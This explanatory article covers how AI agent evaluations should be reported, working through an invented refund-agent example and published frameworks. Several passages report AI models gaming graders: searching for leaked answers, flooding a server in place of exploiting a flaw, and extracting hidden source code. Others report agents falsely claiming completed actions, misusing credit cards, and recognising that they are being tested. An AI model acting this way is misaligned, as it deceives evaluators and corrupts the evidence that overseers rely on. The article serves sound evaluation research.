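# Standardised reporting of safety and reliability evaluations for AI systems

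## What an agent evaluation report is and who reads it

An agent evaluation report describes how an AI agent behaved during testing. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code interpreter. A test can produce thousands of recorded attempts, far more than most readers could go through, so people and software condense them into percentages, scores, grades, small status labels, charts and prose. Developers use these reports to decide whether to release a product, and buyers and governments use them to judge products they did not build. Standardised reporting means that different testers should record and present the same things in the same way, so that a reader can compare two reports and trace a number back to the attempts behind it.

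### How a test works

Suppose a shop builds an agent to handle refund requests. (The shop, the agent and their figures are invented.) The shop starts with a model, the trained network that reads and produces text. To look up an order, the model needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Here the harness contains a function that fetches orders, another that pays out money, and a written refund policy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, stresses in its guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

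A task is one test case with a fixed starting point and a criterion for success. For example, a customer wants a refund on shoes that arrived 40 days ago, but the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. Each attempt at a task is a run. The same agent may take a different path each time, so testers often make several runs per task. The shop makes five runs of each of its 300 tasks, or 1,500 in all. A second language model can play the customer. Public tests of customer-service agents also work this way. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the airline tasks of one such test, τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated traveller, follows a detailed policy document and can call only a limited set of functions.

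Every run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. A grader, which can be a short program, a person or an automated judge, then scores the run. An automated judge is a language model that scores runs or flags violations. A violation is an action that breaks a rule set for the agent, whether or not the task succeeded. An agent can write "your refund is on its way" while the shop's database contains no refund, so the grader should check the database. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test combines several checks. Programs confirm that the ticket is closed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that a refund of no more than 100 went through. A judge rates how clearly the agent explained the resolution.

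On the first run of each task, the old version of the shop's agent passes 249 of the 300 tasks and the new version passes 261. Across all 1,500 runs of the new version, an automated judge flags 45 for violations, none of them severe.

A fault anywhere along this chain can distort the result. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the numerical results of published scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element that made an exact match impossible. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from each change.

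### Capability, reliability and safety

The pass rate on first runs mainly shows capability, meaning whether the agent can do the task. Reliability is a separate property, meaning whether the agent succeeds every time and still succeeds when someone rewords the request or a tool fails. An agent that passes 75% of its runs will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time, if the runs are independent and the tasks equally hard. Testers write pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks.

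In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They used two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), one for general assistants and one made up of the τ-bench airline tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but reliability rose only a little. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The evidence is limited because the study used only one harness per benchmark and 26 airline tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50 tasks.

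Safety concerns the harm that follows when an agent fails or misbehaves. Rabanser and colleagues use the word narrowly, for how often an agent breaks a constraint and how severe the breach is. They treat safety as a dimension of reliability but leave it out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a good average. Reports on the most advanced models use the word more broadly. Testers also examine whether a model could help somebody hack a company or build a biological weapon, and whether it lies or does things that nobody assigned to it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

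A run can pass a benchmark even if the agent behaved badly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined τ-bench runs by three models in airline and retail customer service. Of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, 27% to 78% contained a violation, such as a breach of policy, an invented rule, or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. I would not read the 78% as a rate of serious misconduct, because leaving a customer's question unanswered also counted as a violation, and the judge was GPT-5, one of the three models under test.

 

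Similarly, the shop's 87% pass rate and 3% flag rate do not show how many of the 45 flagged runs passed.

### Construct validity

Even a perfectly graded test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from a phenomenon to a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For the shop, the phenomenon is the proper handling of refund requests and the task is 300 simulated conversations. If all 300 simulated customers are honest, even a perfect score does not support the claim that the agent handles fraudulent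 requests well.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Classifying the papers took judgement, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

Agents are also difficult to evaluate because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem called evaluation awareness. Evaluators raised this concern with NPR in autumn 2026. One of them, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, said it was very hard to ensure that results hold outside the tested settings. But he thought the evidence for some findings was strong, including the finding that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

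### One result in seven forms

The shop can present its result in any of the forms below. The cut-offs for the grade and the badge are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Form | What the reader sees | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation record (the machine-readable data behind a report) | Configuration, scores and 1,500 transcripts | Little about the runs, but the reader gets no guide to what matters |
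| Rate | 87% of tasks passed on the first run; 3% of runs flagged | Which tasks failed, and whether the five runs of a task agreed |
| Composite score (one number from several measures) | 92 out of 100, the average of 87 and the 97% of runs without a flag | Which measure is weak: 97 and 87 the other way round also give 92 |
| Grade | B, where B starts at 85 and A at 95 | The distance to the cut-off |
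| Status badge (a small label that shows a state) | "Passing", where the bar is an 85% pass rate | The bar, the margin and all 45 violations |
| Trend chart | A line from 83% up to 87% | The cause of the rise, which could be a change in the harness or the tasks |
| Paragraph | "The new version resolves more requests, with no severe violations." | The size of the gain, and the milder violations |

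Some of these losses can hide faults in the agent. The rise from 249 to 261 could mean that the new version gained 12 tasks and lost none, or that it gained 40 and lost 28. In the second case, 28 requests that the shop used to handle correctly now go wrong. The 45 flags could come from 45 different tasks, or from nine tasks on which the agent breaks a rule in all five runs. The rate is 3% either way, but the second pattern points to a specific fault that an engineer can look for.

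Answering such questions requires reading the record, which is slow. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need 125 hours to read the shop's 1,500 runs. Research projects are larger. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and used a language model to help inspect the logs. They found agents that searched the web for the benchmark instead of solving the task, or misused credit cards while booking flights. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how an AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses similar tools to find cheating. The centre was then called CAISI, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) calls it CAISSI.

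### Readers and their decisions

An engineer at the shop must decide whether to ship the new version. The 28 possible losses may matter more to her than the 87%. Anthropic recommends two sets of tests for this purpose. Capability tests start with a low pass rate, which leaves room to improve. Regression tests cover what the agent already does and should pass nearly every time, so a drop in their pass rate is a sign that something broke.

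A buyer at another company wants to know whether the agent would work with that company's customers and policy, and how much supervision it would need. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Two buyers can make opposite decisions based on the same success rate. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work but unacceptable where it acts alone.

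*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Burden and colleagues for the claim that regulators, like developers, use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. A regulator will care more about rare, severe failures than about average performance. The 1,500 test runs contained no severe violation, which is welcome, but an agent that goes on to handle a million refunds will meet many situations that the test left out. A member of the public whose refund the agent refuses needs to know whether the refusal was likely to be a mistake. They also need to know whether a person will review it, which a pass rate does not show.

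Few of these readers have 125 hours. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who work on AI policy, all of whom said that policy staff need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. Summaries are also useful to readers who have more time. Nobody can see a 3% violation rate by reading one transcript, and a regulator can compare forty systems from forty short reports but hardly from forty archives. However, whoever writes the summary must decide what to leave out before knowing what the reader will use it for. The shop's "passing" badge omits 45 mild violations. A buyer who plans to have staff approve every refund may not need to know about them, but a buyer with a legal duty to verify identities would want to know whether they included skipped identity checks.

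### From model cards to generated reports

Modern reporting largely goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The proposed model card had nine sections, from intended use to caveats, and broke results down by group, because researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that policymakers and people affected by a model would read the cards, as well as developers. The format spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards. However, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Developers of advanced models now often publish a system card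 with a release, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how developers reached their results, and evaluators told its reporter that no standard governs what evaluation reports include.

Because a document published once goes out of date, researchers have turned to online dashboards that can take in new results. Kapoor and colleagues built a shared leaderboard with a common way of running agents and released all the logs behind it. Rabanser and colleagues put their reliability results on an interactive page. Evaluation Cards adds software that assembles reports from existing repositories, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software shows the same record in two modes. The research mode, for technical readers, lists exactly which test settings are missing, while the default summary mode, for regulators and other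 non-specialists, shows a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues chose not to assign grades or pass marks. Their interviewees mostly liked the result, but there is not yet a systematic study of how well readers use it.

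## What a complete report has to state

Several groups have drafted overlapping lists of what an evaluation report should contain. These lists are meant to help readers understand what a score is evidence for. Readers need to know the purpose of the test, the property the testers wanted to measure, the tasks, the model version, the harness and its settings, and the number of runs. They also need to know who or what graded the runs, how uncertain the result is, where it stops applying, what stake the testers have in it, and what information they withheld.

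### Purpose, construct and tasks

A report should state the evaluation's purpose first, because the purpose determines which other details matter. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), contrasts tests that represent a typical user with tests that represent someone trying to misuse the model. A typical user may ask a question once, while an attacker may rephrase it hundreds of times until one version works. A low rate of harmful answers to questions asked once is therefore weak evidence that the model will withstand an attacker.

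For a test of dangerous capabilities, the statement of purpose should include the threat that the test addresses. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help somebody misuse chemical or biological agents. They ask developers to describe the threat behind each test and to state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. If developers don't set these results before testing, they can see a score of 60% and then decide that the danger begins at 70%.

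A report also has to define the construct, which is the property that the testers want to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to write the definition before testing, list what it leaves out, and measure the construct's parts separately. (The network consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) dates the guide to July 2026.) "Handles refunds well" could cover finding the right order, applying the policy and explaining the decision, so the shop has to state which of these a pass requires.

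Readers also need to know how many tasks there were, where they came from, what form they took and what counted as correct. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to print a sample task with the model's response. They point to OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones. The change may have improved the test, but it also means that o3's score is not directly comparable with scores on the published version.

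One name can also cover several tests. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one organisation's collection of results, where the figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a particular version, MATH-500. Tasks can also go out of date because the right answer changes, as in ISED's example of a question about who is currently prime minister of Canada.

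### Version, harness and settings

A model's name is seldom enough to identify what the testers ran. Reuel and colleagues found that sources might refer to the same model as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact version and the safeguards that were active during the test. A developer who tests only with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once users find a way round them. The settings also matter, including the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer and the amount of reasoning the model may do before answering.

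For agents, the harness can matter as much as the model. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the standard harness and 95% with one its developer built to help it keep track of long tasks. If other models ran on the standard harness, only the 60% is comparable with their scores. A buyer who saw only the 95% could be badly disappointed by the model's performance in a plainer harness, while someone who saw only the 60% would underestimate what the model can do with better support.

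Both scores can be legitimate because they measure different things. According to the network's guide, testers should always score outputs the same way for every model, but may obtain those outputs in different ways. They should hold the prompts and settings constant to compare two models under equal conditions, and look for the conditions that suit a model to find out the most it can do. Testers who repeatedly adjust a prompt or harness may fit it to the particular tasks in the test, so the guide recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

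### Runs, graders and uncertainty

A report has to state the number of runs separately from the number of tasks. A reader who mistook the shop's 1,500 runs for 1,500 tasks would overrate the evidence. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the Princeton University group behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argues that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable performance, and that reports should show how much each task's outcome varies between runs. Failures that recur on the same tasks are easier to fix or avoid than failures that come and go between runs.

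ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If a rival scores 87 on the same number of questions, that alone is weak evidence that the rival is better. The Princeton researchers would also report the worst outcomes and the spread of their severity, because an average counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each.

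Readers can trust a score only as much as they can trust the grader. If people graded the answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to state who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, they want the report to state which model it was, how the developer modified it, and whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones. ISED also asks for the prompt given to the grading model. The network's guide recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automating grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. In the refund test, for example, a program can check the amount paid, but not whether the customer understood the explanation.

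Errors in the answer key can distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers tested whether agents could predict their own failures on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If an agent solves a task and is confident that it did, but the answer key is wrong, the agent appears overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's predictability score improved. A report should therefore list the tasks that the testers removed or corrected.

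Many readers will also want a comparison with people. McCaslin and colleagues criticise claims that a model scores "above human average" when the report does not define whose average. They ask developers to report how they recruited the human participants, how the participants performed, and how the human test differed from the model's. If a human comparison would be unsuitable or impractical, the developer should explain why and offer another reference point.

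### Limits and interests

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. It covers what expertise the evaluators have, who chose and paid them, what access, time and computing power they had, and whether anybody independently reviewed their work. If a developer hires an evaluator for three days and provides only a version of the system with its safeguards on, the evaluator may find no problems because there was little opportunity to find any.

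Published reports have tended to leave out what access and resources evaluators had, and how they were selected and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced systems from 2023 to early 2025, rating each element from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and pay. The scores rest on the researchers' own judgement and measure only openness, so a report that disclosed and justified having no review would get full marks for review. Reporting may also have changed since.

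A discussion of limitations is most useful when it identifies a claim that the test cannot support. Staufer and colleagues found that reports usually discussed limitations in general terms, without tying them to specific choices of method. They also want evaluators to state what would make a result outdated, such as further training of the model or use in a new setting. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether anybody disagreed with the interpretation, and how much time they had to study the results before release. The timing matters because results that arrive just before a launch can hardly influence the decision to launch.

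### What to withhold

Some details are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help with a chemical attack may contain correct instructions for one. A full account of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) would show attackers how to repeat them. ISED recommends that evaluators withhold such material from the public but describe how they created and validated the test, with invented examples where possible. They can give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies, and give the developer the findings needed to fix any faults.

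McCaslin and colleagues also propose a way to reassure the public when a report omits sensitive details. The developer shows those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Readers then don't have to rely on the developer's word alone, but they must trust the third party and know what it saw.

Testers also keep tasks secret so that the test remains useful. Once a benchmark is public, its questions may enter the training data of later models, which can then score well without being able to handle new questions. Developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the tasks substantially reduces the risk, and that evaluators still debate how much to withhold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI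 partnership* describes a recent case, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre and kept private.

Outsiders cannot find errors in tasks they cannot see. τ-bench was public when its faulty answers were found. A tester who withholds tasks should at least have someone independent check a sample of them and report how many were wrong.

### What agents add

Most of these lists suit models that answer questions, and a report on an agent needs several more entries. STREAM's summary checklist has no separate line for an agent's tools or its access to the internet. The network's guide leaves agent tests to other documents because these tests raise further problems, such as how to design the harness and the sandbox (the isolated environment in which an agent works).

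Tool permissions determine what the agent can achieve and how much harm it can do. A refund agent that can only recommend payments needs a different test from one that can make them. The report should list the tools, any limits on each, and the rules the agent had to obey. The Princeton researchers recommend benchmarks with explicit rules of this kind, so that testers can count breaches and grade their severity.

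A report should state whether the agent could reach the internet, which sites the testers blocked, and whether they looked for copied answers, because an agent with internet access can look up a solution instead of working it out. NIST examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 used a solution it had found online in three instances and o3 did so in one, while NIST identified no such case among the other models it examined. The number is small, but each case would count as a success unless somebody read the transcript.

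Limits on steps, time and cost affect the pass rate. An agent that would finish in 40 steps fails if the harness stops it after 30. If the testers allow one agent ten times the budget of another, the comparison partly measures the difference in budget. The report should give the limits, the average use per run, and how the testers counted runs that hit a limit.

A report also needs to state whether a person approved the system's actions during the test. If a person approves each payment, for example, some of the success is due to that person. The Princeton researchers want every claim about an agent to specify whether the agent will assist a person or act alone.

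Finally, the test environment can fail, for example when a database times out or a service returns garbled data. The report has to state how many runs such faults affected and whether the testers kept, discarded or repeated those runs. This applies to both accidental faults and deliberate ones, such as those in the Princeton tests.

Transcripts can reveal problems that summary fields were not designed to capture. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers argue that safety analysis of agents is impossible without them. They had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a set of rules and quote the evidence for each breach. The most common violation across all the models was incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

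### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ partly because they are based on different evidence. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Staufer and colleagues drew on 25 papers and interviews with ten experts. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and designed a short card for general-purpose models.

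For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52, coded 730 separate recommendations and grouped them into five stages. The design stage covers the goals, the construct and any preregistered plan. The stage before execution covers scoring rules, pilot runs, baselines, and checks for contaminated tasks or a model's awareness of the test. Execution covers logs and any changes made during the run. The lifecycle stage covers data access and upkeep, and the final stage covers publication and replication.

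NIST AI 800-2 is guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since. In November 2026 NIST released another draft, on evaluating uplift (how much more a person can do with a model than without it), with comments open until 22 February 2027.

| Proposal | Scope | Distinctive entries | Main gap or limit |
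|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Results that would rule a capability in or out; human comparison; time to study results before release | Covers the quality of reporting, not of the test |
| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Audits of AI systems | Evaluators' expertise, selection, pay and access; independent review; when the result expires | Leaves much technical detail to other guides |
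| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | General-purpose models | Languages and types of input tested; prompting method for each score; a way to challenge claims | Sample cards have no columns for runs or uncertainty |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | All stages of an evaluation | Links from each score to the exact test and metric; first-party or third-party source | Leaves decisions without a published trace to other records |
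| AI 800-2, by NIST | Automated benchmarks, including agent tests | Statistical analysis; results for each task; claims with stated qualifications | Voluntary, and still a draft |
| Post by ISED | Evaluations in general | Conflicts of interest; different detail for different audiences | Principles, not a form to fill in |

None of these alone would be enough for the shop. STREAM would give a buyer the fullest account of the grading, and Audit Cards would add who ran the test and on what terms. The Princeton comment is more useful than either for the agent's permissions and the faults in its environment.

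### A short report for the refund agent

The shop could fit the main entries on about a page. All the details below are invented.

- Purpose: to decide whether the new version should replace the old one for refund requests by chat. The shop decided beforehand that the new version must pass more tasks on the first run and commit no severe violation.
- Construct: correct application of the refund policy to requests from honest customers.
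- Tasks: 300 simulated conversations in English, which staff based on last year's requests. Five runs per task.
- Agent: a commercial language model, version of 3 June, at the provider's default settings. The old version used the March release in the same harness.
- Tools and network: the agent can look up any order and pay out up to 100 euros per request. It has no internet access.
- Limits: 30 steps and 50 cents of computing per run. A run that reaches either limit counts as a failure.
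- Human approval: none during the test. In the live shop, staff approve refunds above 50 euros.
- Faults: the order database timed out in 12 runs. The shop repeated those runs and counted only the repeats.
- Grading: programs check the order database for the correct outcome, and an automated judge flags violations. Nobody has yet compared the judge with human reviewers.
- Results: on the first run, the old version passed 249 of 300 tasks (83%) and the new version 261 (87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 90% by Wilson's method). The judge flagged 45 of the new version's 1,500 runs (3%), none for a severe violation. An attached file gives the outcome of each run by task.
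- Limitations: the test includes no dishonest customers and no language but English. The result lapses if the model, tools or policy change.
- Interests: the team that built the agent also tested it. Nobody outside the shop reviewed the work.
- Withheld: the text of 295 tasks, to keep them out of training data. Buyers can read all transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

Several entries change how a buyer should read the result. The payment limit may explain why no violation was severe, since the agent could not have paid out 5,000 euros. The shop threw away the runs with timeouts, so the test would have missed it if the agent responds to a timeout by paying twice. Until somebody checks the judge, 3% is only the rate of flags, and the true rate of violations could be higher or lower.

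### Extra work and gaming

Forms like this take time to complete. Reuel and colleagues favour standard reporting but acknowledge that checklists duplicate work across teams and that developers have not widely adopted them. McCaslin and colleagues agree that developers write their reports under commercial pressure, but think a clear list would help a hurried team because the team would not have to decide what to include.

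One way to reduce the burden is to accept incomplete forms. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to be useful even when only partly filled in. Developers may leave out whatever is awkward, but a blank on a standard form is easy to notice. Dhar and colleagues filled in a sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, to see what they could recover from published reports. The card has results for 11 capability benchmarks, six of them without a metric, and nothing under safety evaluations or third-party risk assessment. A buyer can ask about these blanks, though they do not prove that nobody did such tests.

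Software can fill in other entries. A harness can log the model version, settings and number of runs, and Reuel and colleagues extract data automatically from existing repositories. Dhar and colleagues suggest that tools could draft a card from technical documents for the developer to correct. But people have to record why the testers chose these tasks and whether their pay depends on the result. Information about selection and pay was the least common element in the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined.

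The more serious objection is that developers could game the reporting, and ISED warns that overly rigid requirements could encourage this. STREAM doubles as a scoring rubric, but it rates only the reporting, so a developer could score highly for a well-documented but poor test. Nor can readers tell from a completed form alone whether its entries are true. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

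Layered disclosure partly addresses this by letting a trusted body with access to the transcripts check claims that the public cannot. Held-out tasks make it harder to train a model for the test. Dhar and colleagues would also require a published procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and deadlines for its response. A buyer who doubts the shop's statement that no violation was severe could then ask for the 45 flagged transcripts, which would take less than four hours to read at five minutes each.

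## How software turns test runs into a report

Software produces most of the numbers in a report like the shop's in eight steps. An error in one step can go unnoticed because the next step accepts whatever it receives. The faults in this table are invented.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | A fault that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Messages, tool calls and settings | One transcript per run | The log has the model's name but not its version |
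| Validate | Transcripts | Files with every required field in the right format | A wrong date in the right format |
| Select | Valid files | The runs that count | The filter drops crashed runs, including crashes that the agent caused |
| Score | Selected runs, with an answer key or rubric | Passes, failures and flags | The judge flags runs that broke no rule |
| Aggregate | Scores | Rates and intervals | A task with six runs gets more weight than one with five |
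| Fill tables and charts | Rates | Tables and charts | An empty cell becomes a zero |
| Write | Tables and transcripts | Paragraphs | "Passed 261 of 300 test tasks" becomes "handles refunds reliably" |
| Publish | The finished report | A dated page | The page still shows the old rate after a correction |

### Logging and validating

Many evaluators run their tests in Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which stores logs in a form that other programs can search. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log can contain everything the model read and wrote, its tool calls and their results, and data such as timestamps and error codes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the grader's input, rubric and decision.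 Without these, nobody can tell later whether the agent or the grader caused a run to fail.

Tool results are worth keeping even when they seem unimportant. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark whose error messages showed the full path of the test's files, including a folder called "benchmark". The model could tell from these messages that it was in a test, and researchers discovered this only later.

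Each framework has its own log format, which makes results hard to compare. The model LLaMA 65B, for example, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, because the testers used different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format, with converters for Inspect and two other frameworks. By May 2026 the project's public repository held more than 200,000 results.

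A record in this format is a JSON file, which is plain text with named fields. It covers a whole evaluation, so the shop would need one file for its 1,500 runs, plus an optional companion file with the details of each run. The fields fall into five blocks:

- the source of the result, including whether the model's developer ran the test
- the model, and the service or software through which the testers used it
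- the settings, such as temperature
- the scores, with the range and direction of each metric
- the data on individual runs, where available.

The direction of a metric matters because a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity scale but poor on a coding-success scale.

A validation program then checks that the required fields are present, have the right type of content, and contain only allowed values. It cannot check whether those values are true, so if someone enters a pass rate of 0.78 instead of 0.87, the file is still valid.

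If a setting is unknown, the record lists it as unknown instead of giving the usual value. Settings are often unknown. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats among their sources and calculated how often each field was filled in for each format. On average across the formats, 100% of results included the model's name, 27% included the service that ran the model, and 23% included the temperature.

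### Which runs count

Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing a set of hacking tests. Removing a run is reasonable if the testers' own equipment failed, but it hides a failure if the agent got stuck in a loop and crashed the program. The rule for removing runs should therefore depend on why a run stopped.

Refusals also need a scoring rule. The scores in those hacking tests were unexpectedly low, and manual reading showed that agents had declined some steps as too dangerous or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of these cases. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes refusals and faulty tool use that AISI staff had found in an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts. In a test of whether a model could carry out an attack, a refusal is weak evidence that it could not, but an agent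 that refuses to help a customer who needs a refund has failed the run.

Cheating is harder to handle because a cheating run looks like a success. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past transcripts at NIST's AI centre for runs in which a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers built it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. In the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, for instance, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw, and the scoring program checks for an effect such as an unresponsive server. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes how GPT-4o ignored the flaw and flooded the server with random data until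 it stopped responding.

At least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs contained a success of this kind. The share was much smaller on Cybench (0.3%) and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for gaming). Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

To find these cases, the centre had three language models read each transcript alongside a rubric and the intended solution. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and listed the messages it relied on. The centre reported cases with an average confidence of 5 or more. People confirmed every successful case, but the models may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds.

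Some models cheat more than others, so even rare cheating can distort a comparison. Counting cheating runs as successes puts models that cheat less at a disadvantage. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding these runs if they are few, and having the scoring system mark them as failures if they are common. NIST also rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to warn that an attempt fails if it brings down the server without using the flaw being tested.

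### Three time horizons for one model

The choice between these treatments can decide the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, measures capability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person needs. It does not measure how long the agent can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. For a strong model, that point depends heavily on the longest tasks.

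In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
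| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could have. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

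METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The shop could face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose nine of its 45 flags are on first runs it counted as passes. If it counts those runs as failures, the new version passes 252 tasks instead of 261, and its lead over the old version shrinks from 12 tasks to three. If it discards them, the pass rate is 252 out of 291, which still rounds to 87%. The shop should choose a rule before it sees the results, apply it to both versions, and report the alternatives if they would change the decision.

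### Correcting for the judge's errors

An automated judge can miss a violation or flag a run that broke no rule. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The runs that it flags are then 80% of the violations plus 2% of the clean runs. Solving for the unknown rate of violations gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

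violation rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

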